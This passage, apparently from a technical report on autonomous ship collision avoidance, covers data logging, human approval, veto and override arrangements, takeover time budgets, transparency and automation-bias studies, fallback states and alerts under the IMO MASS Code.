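| Tracks | 0.55 gigabytes | 17 gigabytes |
| Candidates and costs | 0.12 gigabytes | 3.7 gigabytes |
| Radar echoes | 145 gigabytes | 4.3 terabytes |
| Compressed video | 432 gigabytes | 13 terabytes |
| Uncompressed video | 107 terabytes | 3,200 terabytes |

Real ships will differ, but probably not by enough to change the order of the list. Compressed video takes up nearly 800 times as much space as the tracks. The tracks, candidates and costs together need about 63 kilobits per second, so a ship could send them ashore continuously over a modest satellite link. Two days of this data take up 1.4 gigabytes, so there is little reason to leave it out of the protected capsules. It could also be kept for years, which would solve the auditor's problem with the 30-day minimum.

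Tracks alone are not enough, however, because they contain only what the tracker found. Thirty days of compressed video would fit on a single large hard disk and would let a person check whether a boat was visible. Replaying that video through the camera network is less reliable. If the network originally processed uncompressed images, it may miss a faint boat in the compressed copy that it detected on the day, or detect one that it missed. One solution is to compress the video before the network receives it, so that the log contains exactly what the network processed, although this may make detection slightly worse.

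Another solution is to keep the most detailed data only for important moments. Car makers face the same choice, and *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* reports complaints that existing car recorders store too little data to reconstruct how a vehicle behaved around an accident. It also describes a "Smart Black Box" that adds more detailed data when they seem valuable and discards the rest to make space.

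On a ship, better triggers than a small CPA distance are an override by the supervisor, a disagreement between radar and camera, or a button that anyone on watch can press. CPA distance depends on the tracker, so it would fail for a boat that the tracker never found. A buffer holding the last 15 minutes of uncompressed video, about 1.1 terabytes on these assumptions, would then include the start of an encounter like the crossing. None of these triggers would help if a large ship ran down a small boat without anyone noticing, which is the best reason to keep the compressed video for the full 30 days.

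## Human supervision and the power to intervene

In the decision record for the crossing encounter, the supervisor accepted the turn 25 seconds after the explanation appeared. The record doesn't show whether the supervisor could have rejected it. That depends on what they knew, how long they had to respond, and what the ship would have done without an answer.

### Approval, veto and override

A supplier can divide the decision between the system and the supervisor in three main ways.

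| Arrangement | If the supervisor does nothing | What the supervisor needs to know | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: the system proposes and waits | The ship holds its course | The proposed manoeuvre, the reason for it, the best alternative and the deadline for an answer | Before the deadline |
| Veto: the system acts when a countdown ends | The ship makes the manoeuvre | The same, and that a countdown is running | Early enough to choose something better |
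| Override: the system acts by itself while the supervisor watches | The ship does whatever the system decides | What the ship is doing, what it will do next and when it ought to act | All the time |

Requiring a supervisor's approval is the best protection against a bad proposal, but it works worst when the supervisor is absent. In the crossing encounter, a ship that waits for an answer and never gets one will collide, so a system that needs approval also needs a plan for when the supervisor doesn't respond. With a veto, the system acts unless the supervisor objects, so both good and bad turns go ahead when the supervisor is absent. The log also doesn't show whether the supervisor agreed or never looked, unless the system asks for an acknowledgement.

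Override is probably the hardest form of supervision, because the supervisor has to notice when the system fails to act. For example, a planner might ignore other ships until the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) falls below 12 minutes. Inaction is then normal at 13 minutes but means that something is wrong at 11. A supervisor who doesn't know the threshold can't tell normal inaction from a fault, so the screen should show when the system will act as well as what it will do.

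The four officers in Jose and colleagues' study gave approval, but without a deadline.

### What the MASS Code recommends

In paragraph II/8.7, IMO recommends that the people managing a MASS be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override if required. All three arrangements fit this wording. The Code is stricter about voyage plans, which an autonomous navigation system should not be able to use or change without the master's approval. The paragraph on collision avoidance contains no such condition. This difference is sensible because a master usually has hours to read a voyage plan.

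Every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time and each has enough time to become familiar with the ship before taking over. The manning chapter does not prevent one master from being responsible for several ships.

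Crew and remote operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. The Code gives no figure for "ample time".

Under paragraph II/10.7, the software should deliver accurate, timely and unambiguous information, let operators check at any time how well the system is performing, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption. To help operators check performance, IMO mentions timely indicators of task status. An indicator such as "Turning to 030°, now at 012°" would let the supervisor see that the ship is following its plan, but would not help them judge the plan itself.

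Under paragraph III/16.5, the means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems they control, and able to give control immediately. A button that only sends a request to the planner's computer is not independent, because it would fail whenever the computer froze. For a remote operator, "immediately" can only mean as fast as the connection allows.

Even an immediate takeover can be dangerous if nobody has decided what the ship will do next. Suppose the starboard turn begins five minutes into the encounter, and the supervisor takes over when the ship has turned only 10 of the planned 30 degrees. If the autopilot holds that heading while the supervisor thinks, the ships will pass about a quarter of a mile apart instead of 0.7 miles. Before anyone presses the takeover button, the screen should therefore show which course the ship will hold afterwards.

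### A time budget for the crossing

The supervisor in the crossing encounter does not really have 15 minutes. If the 30-degree starboard turn takes effect after t minutes, the passing distance in nautical miles is

d(t) = 1.1 × (1 − t/15)

If the owner wants ships to pass at least half a mile apart, the turn must take effect within 8.2 minutes. The steps below use invented but plausible times and treat the ship's gradual response as a simple delay.

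| Step | Minutes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The tracker detects and confirms the other ship | 1 | 1 |
| The planner waits for its 12-minute threshold | 2 | 3 |
| The supervisor notices the alert | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| The supervisor reads the proposal and the explanation | 0.5 | 4 |
| The supervisor checks the radar and camera and decides | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| The ship responds | 1.5 | 7 |

The ships pass 0.6 miles apart, and the supervisor has a little over a minute to spare. Reading the explanation reduces the passing distance by about 70 metres, while the planner's wait for its threshold reduces it by 270 metres. A supplier who needs to save time should therefore look at the threshold before shortening the explanation.

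The ship needs a minute and a half to respond, so according to the table the supervisor has to decide by 6.7 minutes, which is 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the proposal appears. A veto countdown should not run longer than that. A supervisor who agrees with the manoeuvre should be able to end the countdown early, because waiting reduces the passing distance.

All this assumes that the supervisor is at the screen, but on some ships the system might call an officer from a cabin. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. Their answers averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The more experienced mariners did not give shorter times.

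In the crossing example, the average emergency response time, plus half a minute for the decision, gives a passing distance of just over half a mile. Nine of the 47 masters needed five minutes in an emergency, which would reduce the distance to less than 0.4 miles. At the routine pace, it falls below 0.3 miles. The longest emergency response time in the survey was ten minutes, and a turn made that late would take effect at the moment of collision. Such a call therefore needs to convey its urgency first.

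These times are what a small sample of people remembered, and a remote operator doesn't have to climb stairs. Wróbel and colleagues cite estimates of about 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room. But *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, a 2024 review by Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, cites research in which people took over automated ships more slowly than expected. A supplier should measure the time with its own screens and operators before putting a figure in the design documents.

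### One supervisor with several ships

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, thinks one operator will probably oversee several ships on long ocean passages. Suppose a supervisor has three ships that each meet the same crossing situation at the same moment. The supervisor notices all three alerts at once but deals with them in turn, and needs half a minute to get used to each new ship.

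| Ship | Supervisor decides after | Turn takes effect after | Passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5 min | 7 min | 0.6 nautical miles |
| Second | 8 min | 9.5 min | 0.4 nautical miles |
| Third | 10.5 min | 12 min | 0.2 nautical miles |

Only the first ship keeps the half-mile distance, although the supervisor has done nothing wrong.

Three simultaneous encounters are unlikely in open water. If a supervisor oversees three ships, each ship produces one alert an hour at random, and each alert takes two and a half minutes to handle, about 8 per cent of alerts will arrive while the supervisor is busy with another ship. With ten ships, the share rises to nearly 40 per cent. Alerts are not entirely random, because fog can affect several ships in the same area and a software fault can affect every ship that runs the same version.

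In an experiment reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had navigators and video gamers supervise simulated ships and intervene when necessary. Participants performed worse when they supervised three ships, when time was short, and when they had no decision support system. Long periods of monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, and neither group did better than the other.

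The MASS Code's manning chapter sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but IMO suggests that a flag state may need to review its approval when a remote operations centre that controls one MASS adds a second. Workstations that show alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and allow the operator to pass a ship's alerts to another workstation. Passing them on helps only if someone at the other workstation has time to handle them. Sorting by ship does not show which ship to deal with first, so each alert also needs to show the deadline for its decision.

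### Whether seeing more helps

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes how van de Merwe and colleagues prepared the most relevant experiment. They designed a radar display with three layers of information. The first shows the system's decision, including the planned track for the next 18 minutes and whether own ship will give way. The second adds the ships that the system classifies as a risk and the directions in which own ship can safely manoeuvre. The third adds every tracked ship and the state of the sensors. They also prepared 70 traffic situations. Own ship could turn freely in half of them, and obstacles limited its choices in the other half.

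Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports a controlled experiment with 34 navigators in which transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Van de Merwe concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision.

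This is good evidence that a well-designed display can inform navigators without overloading them. It is weaker evidence that navigators will catch a system's mistakes, because the researchers planned to have participants evaluate how understandable each situation was and left technical failures out of the situations they prepared. The layers also do not explain why the system selects a turn instead of a reduction in speed.

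Other studies are less favourable. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness. The researchers also saw a tendency towards passive decision-making, possibly because supervisors who understand a plan well are more comfortable letting it proceed.

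The findings on workload are mixed too. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 studies from various fields. In one, participants looked at the display for longer when it showed more information. In another, participants reported a higher workload, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text. Others found no difference or a lower workload. Pictures on a chart may therefore be a better way to add information than more sentences.

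*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* suggests that the benefit of transparency depends on the kind of automation. In two experiments on plant operation, transparency helped people who worked with automated components. In a third, the automation took over whole procedures, and the benefit did not appear. A system that chooses and carries out a manoeuvre resembles the third case more than the first two.

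### Following wrong advice

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested whether people can tell good collision-avoidance advice from bad. Psychology students steered a ship in a simple online simulation. In each of 40 encounters, software recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students had eight seconds to decide. The software scored the turns much as the planner in the crossing encounter does, by adding up penalties for a small passing distance, a detour and breaking the rules.

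In the first experiment, with 72 students, the software recommended the wrong turn in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. The researchers told the students beforehand that the software took the collision regulations into account. When it correctly recommended a left turn, which went against the basic rule they had learned, 61 per cent followed it, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study whose software ignored the regulations. Students followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier study.

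Briefly explaining its design before the task may help people decide when to follow the system. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because the software had changed along with the instructions. But briefing supervisors in advance takes no time during an encounter, and it gives them the kind of general understanding that the MASS Code most clearly recommends.

The second experiment tested the effect of information given at the moment of decision. Half of the 56 students saw a confidence rating beside each recommendation. The software now recommended the wrong turn in 8 of the 32 encounters. Students who saw ratings followed the wrong advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ratings did not improve students' use of correct advice either.

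The confidence ratings may be part of the problem. In the hardest encounters, the software was wrong 41 per cent of the time and displayed a confidence of 65 to 69 per cent. In the easiest, it was never wrong and displayed 75 to 80 per cent. The displayed confidence differed by only about ten points, so the students had little warning of how much less reliable the software was in the hardest encounters. This is a reason to test whether confidence ratings match actual error rates before showing them to a supervisor, not to abandon them.

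Following the wrong advice was not always dangerous in this experiment. Students who followed it passed more than twice as far from the other ship as those who rejected it. The advice was wrong according to the software's combined score, which included efficiency and compliance with the rules. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how readily people follow poor advice than of how often they would collide.

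Asking supervisors whether they trust a system cannot replace such tests. In the first experiment, differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed the advice. Trust also changes during an encounter. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance scenarios*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) had 26 people with varied maritime experience watch an autonomous ship avoid another ship approaching from starboard. Their trust built up while the ship sailed normally, fell sharply while it chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. They trusted the ship less when it acted very early or very late.

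If trust falls as the turn begins, a supervisor may be most tempted to override the system then, and an override halfway through a turn can leave the ship on a worse course than either the system's plan or the supervisor's. Explaining the turn before it begins gives the supervisor time to object while it is still safe to do so.

### Watching for hours

Experiments last minutes or hours, and participants know that something is about to happen, whereas a real watch is mostly uneventful. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch has said that humans "do not make good monitors", and Wróbel and colleagues note that people's minds drift when a task does not need constant interaction. IMO recommends designing watchkeeping duties to keep people attentive, but does not explain how.

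Alarms are the usual remedy, but they can be switched off. The tanker Hafnia Nile had its collision alarms switched off when it collided with another tanker, Ceres I, north-east of Singapore in July 2024. In busy water, an alarm can sound repeatedly for ships that will pass safely, which makes it more tempting to switch off. The decision record should therefore include the alarm setting. On a supervised MASS, the remote operations centre should also be able to see that someone has turned an alarm off.

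A master may learn little about the situation even from a working alarm. Wróbel's group asked the masters about the most stressful time an officer had called them to the bridge. Of the 37 who answered, 27 said the officer's handover had been effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. An officer can say what has changed, what they have already tried and how much time is left. A system could include most of this in its first message: "Crossing ship to starboard, collision in 12 minutes. Proposed: 30° to starboard. Decide within 3 min 40 s."

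Simulators can show whether such messages work on people who are not expecting them. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), researchers at Newcastle University had 60 seafarers keep watch on a simulated bridge and studied how they recognised and diagnosed a failing autopilot. A supplier could run a similar test with a planner that stops reacting to one ship without giving an alert.

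### Real and nominal approval

The best argument for mandatory approval is that a navigator has information the planner lacks. They may see a fishing boat that the tracker has missed, or have just heard over the radio what the other ship intends to do. Approval also gives them a reason to look, which a system that acts by itself does not. In open water, waiting for approval does little harm, because losing a few hundred metres of passing distance hardly matters when the planner starts early.

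However, a supervisor can reject good proposals as well as bad ones. In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, the software alone chose the correct turn in 24 of 32 encounters. The students followed its correct advice about 75 per cent of the time and its wrong advice about 57 per cent. If the software had needed their approval, it would have made the correct turn in at most 21 or 22 encounters, because the students rejected more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

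Whether approval is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor catches, and f the share of good proposals that the supervisor rejects. Let K be the number of needless rejections that would do as much harm as one bad manoeuvre. Leaving delay aside, approval does more good than harm if

K > (1 − e)f / (ec)

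If a system is wrong once in 100 proposals, K has to be above 56 with the students' values of c and f. That may well be true at sea, since a needless rejection usually leads to another safe manoeuvre, while a bad manoeuvre can sink a ship. For a navigator who caught nine errors in ten and rejected only one good proposal in 50, the threshold would be little more than 2. The students were beginners with eight seconds to decide, so licensed navigators should come much closer to this lower threshold, though nobody has yet shown how close.

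The formula also shows how approval can become nominal. As a system improves, e falls and the required K rises. But c probably falls too, because a supervisor who has accepted 500 good proposals in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. If the supervisor also has three ships to watch and only a few seconds for each, they are no longer deciding anything. The log still shows their name beside "accepted", so they may get the blame for a decision they had no real power to change.

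An owner can check whether this has happened by mixing wrong proposals into simulator sessions and counting how many the supervisors accept. This count gives c, and the supervisors' responses to the good proposals in the same session give f. Without both numbers, a requirement for human approval only establishes who will be responsible.

A ship also doesn't need to use the same arrangement for the whole voyage. IMO recommends that the concept of operations describe how a ship changes modes and the criteria for doing so, which could include the time available. The system would wait for approval when the deadline leaves clearly more time than supervisors have needed in tests, and would otherwise start a veto countdown that ends at the deadline. In the example with three ships, the second and third would then turn at 6.7 minutes and still pass half a mile from the other ship. The screen would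 have to make the change of mode obvious, because a supervisor who thinks the ship is waiting for an answer may take their time when it is about to turn.

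## Fallback states and the limits of defaulting to manual control

Approval, veto and override all depend on the system still being able to propose something sensible. It may not be able to if a sensor has failed, the link to shore has dropped or the traffic leaves no good manoeuvre. Handing the ship to a person may not solve the problem, because the failure that stops the software may also take away the link, information or time that person needs. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the ship will do on its own.

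### From normal operation to contingency plan

IMO sets out a sequence in paragraphs II/8.3 to II/8.5 of the MASS Code that depends on two kinds of limit. The operational design domain applies to one system, such as the cameras, while the operational envelope applies to the whole ship. The envelope should already allow for all reasonably foreseeable degraded states, so losing one system need not take the ship outside it.

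Suppose salt spray blinds a ship's cameras. The camera system has left its design domain, and the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship's envelope allows sailing on radar and AIS alone, the ship carries on. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state, perhaps holding a steady course at low speed while the system calls the master. If the engine does not respond to the order to slow down, the fallback has failed and a contingency plan begins, which might include warning nearby ships and calling a tug.

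| State | Condition | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Every system is inside its design domain | A system leaves its domain (degraded state), or the ship leaves its envelope (fallback state) |
| Degraded state | A system is outside its domain, but the ship is inside its envelope | The system recovers (normal operation), or the ship leaves its envelope (fallback state) |
| Fallback state | The ship is outside its envelope and following a predefined response | The ship returns to its envelope (normal operation), or the response fails (contingency plan) |
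| Contingency plan | No fallback state is available or effective | People regain control and complete the recovery procedure |

The Code also defines an "unsafe state", in which a system is outside its envelope but not in a fallback state. A ship enters this state, at least briefly, whenever a fallback starts late.

The terms are not entirely consistent. Normal operation means any operation within the envelope, so a degraded ship is, strictly, still operating normally. But paragraph II/9.6.2 uses "fallback state" for any system that continues at a reduced level of performance, so own ship would be in fallback as soon as it lost its cameras. The difference matters because a fallback state needs its own risk assessment, an entry in the ship's certificate record and a notice to the operators. The definition is a better guide than the paragraph's wording, and the concept of operations should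 specify which meaning it uses.

Losing a camera may be only a degraded state or something worse, depending on where the ship is. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, studied remotely controlled inland ships for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterways agency. They disagreed with experts who told them that an operator who loses the camera picture can simply navigate by radar, as in fog. In fog, only vessels navigating by radar may sail on these waters, but on a clear day small boats that radar may not pick up also use the river. Losing the cameras can therefore be more dangerous on a clear day than in fog, and an envelope that only requires "cameras or radar" would not account for this.

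### What sets a fallback off

Each trigger needs a measurable limit, and each limit can fail in two directions.

| Trigger | How the system detects it | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Regular test messages stop arriving | A short gap under a bridge | An intruder is sending the messages |
| Sensor disagreement | Radar and AIS place one ship further apart than their errors allow | The tracker has matched two neighbouring ships wrongly | Neither sensor detects the ship |
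| Low confidence | A score falls below a limit, or the camera image is unlike earlier ones | Odd light on the water | The software confidently takes a diver's flag for a buoy |
| No acceptable manoeuvre | Even the best candidate's penalty is above a limit | The planner expects every yacht to hold its course | The tracker has missed a boat |
| No answer from the supervisor | The deadline passes without a decision | The supervisor is still checking the radar | The supervisor accepts without reading |

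A system might raise a sensor-disagreement alarm when a ship's radar and AIS positions differ by more than 120 metres. If the gap varies at random with a standard deviation of 40 metres, healthy sensors exceed this limit only 0.27 per cent of the time. But a system that checks 50 ships every ten seconds makes 432,000 comparisons a day, which gives nearly 1,200 false alarms. Requiring three breaches in a row reduces this to about one every four months, but delays the alarm by 20 seconds, which reduces the passing distance in the crossing encounter by 45 metres. The four-month figure assumes that successive errors are independent. A badly aligned radar repeats the same error every time, so the supplier has to measure the real rate at sea.

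Even rare false alarms can outnumber real ones. If the tracker fails once in 10,000 hours, and a detector catches 99 per cent of failures but raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false. This would be tolerable if the ship only slowed by two knots each time, but ten needless stops in a busy traffic lane might do more harm than the failure they guard against. A drastic response should therefore require stronger evidence than a mild one.

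Some triggers can start a fallback before the function is lost. Schipper and Hijdra observed an arrangement with three independent data channels. They suggest that any two should carry everything the operator needs, and that remote operation should end when only one is left. That channel would still carry the position, rate of turn, speed, radar picture, and steering and engine controls, so the operator would give up control while still able to steer the ship. IMO similarly includes a loss of redundancy among the events that should raise an alert.

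A fallback that triggers only when no acceptable manoeuvre remains usually comes too late. *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts*, a report from the confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP, describes an uncrewed vessel leaving a fuelling jetty with its support boat. Yachts entering the harbour surrounded them, and neither could manoeuvre safely, so every fallback was poor. A limit on the number of nearby vessels, checked before departure, would have kept the vessel at the jetty. CHIRP also advises delaying departure when the situation is unclear.

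In case a supervisor doesn't respond, it helps to make acknowledging an alert a separate step from deciding what to do. If nobody acknowledges the alert within, say, 30 seconds, the system can call a second person long before the deadline for the manoeuvre. Collision warnings should have the kind of automatic second alarm that IMO recommends for unacknowledged fire alarms, which sounds at the control stations and throughout the ship.

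The system also needs a condition for leaving fallback. Otherwise, a link that returns for five seconds at a time would make the ship speed up and slow down repeatedly, which would confuse nearby crews. A supplier could require two minutes of stable connection before the ship resumes its voyage.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | What has to work | Where it can create danger |
|---|---|---|
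| Hand control to a person | The link or a crewed bridge, and someone ready to act | Wherever time is shorter than the takeover |
| Slow down | The engine | Ahead of faster traffic, or in a current that needs speed to steer against |
| Stop | The engine, and enough room | In a traffic lane, or on another ship's planned track |
| Hold position | Thrusters, power and a reliable position | In strong wind, or next to a hazard such as a fire |
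| Anchor | The anchor gear, a low speed and a suitable depth | Over cables, in a channel, or where the anchor drags |
| Follow a precomputed safe route | Steering and a reliable position | Where another vessel has since moved onto the route |

Stopping is the usual fallback for a car or a factory robot, but its safety for a ship depends on when it begins. Suppose own ship, at 12 knots, needs a mile and ten minutes to stop. If it begins three minutes into the crossing encounter, it passes 1.4 miles from the other ship, further than the starboard turn would achieve. If it begins after ten minutes, it passes about 0.2 miles away and comes to rest on the other ship's track. A ship following one mile behind would reach the same spot at the same moment, and own ship could hardly steer clear without water flowing past its rudder.

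The result is worse if the other ship fails instead. Suppose own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at the start, as planned, to pass behind the other ship. A little over a minute later, the other ship loses its link and stops. It comes to rest on own ship's new course, about six minutes before own ship gets there. An automatic stop defeats the purpose of Rule 17, because the give-way ship can no longer plan around a steady course and speed.

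After losing its link, a stand-on ship should normally keep going for the moment, but a give-way ship that keeps going will collide. A fallback table that gives only one response to a lost link, whether "stop" or "hold course", is therefore wrong for one of the two ships.

Harbour tests support the same conclusion. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, asked people which actions would be acceptable for a small research vessel in 40 scenes containing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. Holding position was acceptable in 45 per cent of the scenes, and taking the route furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50 per cent. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, chose an acceptable action in 68 per cent but took about 16 seconds. On a faster setting, it took 7 seconds and chose an acceptable action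 in 60 per cent.

In ten simulated fire scenes, the model's choices left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The distances are small because the vessel moved at one knot. All the scenes came from one harbour, and the researchers used an AI image editor to add the fires and signs. The vessel started at rest, so holding position needed no stopping distance. For a loaded cargo ship under way, the 45 per cent figure is probably too favourable to stopping.

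IMO lets the submitter choose the fallback response, but the response should be testable, and being in a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. The machinery should support these states and tolerate a lost communications link, and it should be possible to drop the anchor remotely or automatically.

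The certificate record has a table for the result, listing the conditions of entry and the response to each, with any differences between voyage phases and the order in which to try them. For own ship, the entries for a lost link in open water might read:

- Give-way ship in an encounter: make the last proposed turn, then hold the new course until the other ship is clear.
- Stand-on ship in an encounter: keep course and speed, and manoeuvre only when Rule 17 allows or requires it.
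- No ship within six miles: slow to 5 knots on the planned route, and go to the nearest listed anchorage if the link is still down after 30 minutes.

The first two entries work only if the onboard collision-avoidance system is still running. If the same fault has stopped it, the ship needs a simpler response from an independent system.

Two projects have defined such responses in practice, though neither was an approval under the adopted Code. Christensen and colleagues based theirs on a late draft of it. After an alert, their vessel either holds its position or follows one short, straight path at one knot, chosen from at most 15 that a camera check has found to lie on open water. It never changes the voyage plan, and the operator's joystick takes effect immediately. On the Rhine, the supplier whose data Schipper and Hijdra analysed sets the engines to idle and the rudder to zero before control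 is handed over. This procedure is sound for a planned handover on a straight, empty stretch of river, but it does not make a ship safer if the ship then drifts through a bend with its engines idle.

### Testing the rule "default to manual"

A rule that hands control to a person whenever the software has a problem is easy to write and makes it clear who is responsible. It works only if someone is present, alert and aware of what is happening, and if their commands reach the ship.

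The last condition fails in the case where people most often invoke the rule. When a remotely controlled inland ship loses its data connection entirely, Schipper and Hijdra expect it to be "not under command", the formal status of a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the navigation rules require. It would probably still be moving forward and perhaps turning. They conclude that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship can switch automatically to a mode that holds a safe position or track. A track pilot, which steers along a preset line, does not count unless it can also detect and avoid other vessels, bridges and locks.

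They would not give the remote operator a button to drop control at once unless the ship had such a fallback mode. Without one, pressing the button would leave nobody in control, so the operator should keep steering until someone in the wheelhouse takes over.

A working link to the remote operations centre can be worse than no link if an intruder has broken into the centre, because handing over control would give the intruder the ship. IMO recommends a separate means of cutting off a compromised centre. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it has a secure connection, or people should take control from another location, possibly on board.

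Schipper and Hijdra assume that a boatmaster called to an empty wheelhouse needs at least three minutes to take over, which is close to the average that the masters in Wróbel and colleagues' survey gave for emergencies. Suppose own ship's link fails ten minutes into the crossing encounter, before the ship has turned, and the master is in a cabin. The takeover takes three minutes and the ship takes another minute and a half to respond, so the turn takes effect half a minute before the projected collision. The ships' centres would pass about 70 metres apart, which for large ships means a collision. If the system instead turned the ship as soon as the link failed, they would pass a quarter of a mile apart.

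People already at a screen are faster, though Christensen and colleagues cite initial experiments on inland vessels that suggest they still take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. In the simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues, participants did worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and they had been watching for at most half an hour. A supplier therefore shouldn't treat 20 seconds as typical of a real watch.

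On today's ships, masters usually have more time than this. Those in the survey recalled having an average of 10.3 minutes to resolve the situation in their most recent emergency call, and 8.1 minutes in their most stressful one. But those calls came from an officer who had seen the trouble coming. Software that alerts the master only when it reaches its limit may leave much less time. Its alarm would also have to replace the officer's handover, which the masters had found more useful than alarms.

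The Rhine data cover about five months, during which the supplier's system recorded 14 handovers and seven hours of remote control on a 96-metre freighter. Six of the handovers were only short tests, and Schipper and Hijdra found no sign of an emergency just before or after the other eight. The handovers were planned, with people ready at both ends, so they show only that a careful procedure works when nothing has gone wrong.

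Porathe expects that operators of mature systems will seldom need to intervene and will gradually lose their skills and "ship sense" as a result. A rule that defaults to manual control would then leave the hardest situations to operators who have little practice, even in routine ones.

In open water, with ten minutes to spare and an officer on the bridge, human takeover may well still be the best response. But the rule should change so that the system requests a takeover while already carrying out a response that stays safe if nobody answers. Control would pass only when someone confirms that they have it. A protocol could require the submitter to show, for each trigger, how long that response stays safe and how long a takeover takes in tests. If the takeover takes longer than the response stays safe, somebody has to be at the controls already.

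### What the system should tell the supervisor

Under paragraph II/13.4, the ship should raise an alert when it enters a fallback state or recognises that it needs to, and another if it cannot enter one. It should also raise an alert when a critical system has left its design domain or is about to, which may give the supervisor a few minutes' warning.

IMO also recommends that an alert give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose what to do, and that one situation produce only one alert where practicable. A single radar failure could otherwise trigger separate alerts for a radar fault, a tracker fault, a sensor disagreement and the fallback within seconds. The system should show the fallback alert first and list the others beneath it.

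If radar and AIS disagree about the crossing ship's speed five minutes into the encounter, the alert might read: "Fallback. Radar and AIS disagree on crossing ship's speed (12 or 9 knots). Now turning to 030°. Ship bears 045°, 2.8 miles. To change this, take over by 10:48." This gives the supervisor the cause, the current action, the danger and the deadline. The explanation for turning rather than slowing down can wait until the supervisor asks for it.

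Five trial runs with Christensen's vessel support this order. Operators wanted short phrases instead of dense text, and a permanent display of who or what was in control. They also wanted the hazard's distance and bearing drawn on the camera image, and the time the system last detected it. These requests come from only five sessions and a single scenario, so they are only suggestions for design, but they agree with what the masters said about alarms.

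IMO recommends that a ship be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but a ship that has lost its link can't do this. The remote operations centre has to infer the fallback from the loss of contact. It therefore needs its own timer and a copy of the ship's fallback table, so that its screen can show "No contact for 40 seconds. Ship should now be turning to 030°". The operator can then tell nearby ships and the coastguard what to expect. A fault in the centre itself may cut contact with several ships at once. IMO recommends treating abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as alarms.

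### When no explanation arrives

The Code does not recommend a fallback when software fails to explain a decision, and using one would usually be a mistake. In a system like the one Jose and colleagues built, the planner chooses the manoeuvre and a separate step writes the explanation. If that step crashes, the manoeuvre is still as sound as it was. Stopping it halfway would cause a bigger problem than the missing explanation.

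The system should treat a missing explanation as a degraded state. It should display a notice that the explanation is unavailable, show the planned track and passing distance, and log the failure. If the supervisor's approval is needed and there is time, the planner can hold its proposal while the software tries again to produce the explanation. If there isn't time, the supervisor has to decide from the track and the radar.

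An explanation that contradicts the planner is more serious. If the screen cites Rule 15 but the COLREGs penalty is the same for both turns, either the explanation or the planner's data is wrong. The software can recalculate the penalties from the stored inputs. If the chosen manoeuvre still has the lowest total, only the explanation was wrong and the system can withdraw it. If another manoeuvre has a lower total, the planner is unreliable, which is a reason to enter a fallback state that doesn't depend on it.

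Christensen and colleagues' system treats the two failures alike. Its model returns the number of the chosen path in the same output as three short text fields describing the scene, its implications and the action to take. If the output arrives too late or doesn't fit the required format, the vessel holds its position and notifies the operator. This is cautious, since a garbled answer casts doubt on the choice as well as the text. But holding position was unacceptable in more than half of their scenes, so a formatting error in an explanation could prevent a better manoeuvre. Checking the path number separately from the text would let the system discard a faulty explanation and keep a valid choice.

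## Surveys and audits of the system and its explanations

Surveys and audits check whether the flag state's approval of a ship still holds. The ship's documents, fallback table and explanations may all be correct on the day of approval, but a year later the supplier may have updated the planner several times and new supervisors may have taken over.

### The survey cycle

IMO sets out the survey cycle in paragraph II/5.2 of the MASS Code. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, surveys the ship and issues or endorses its MASS Safety Certificate.

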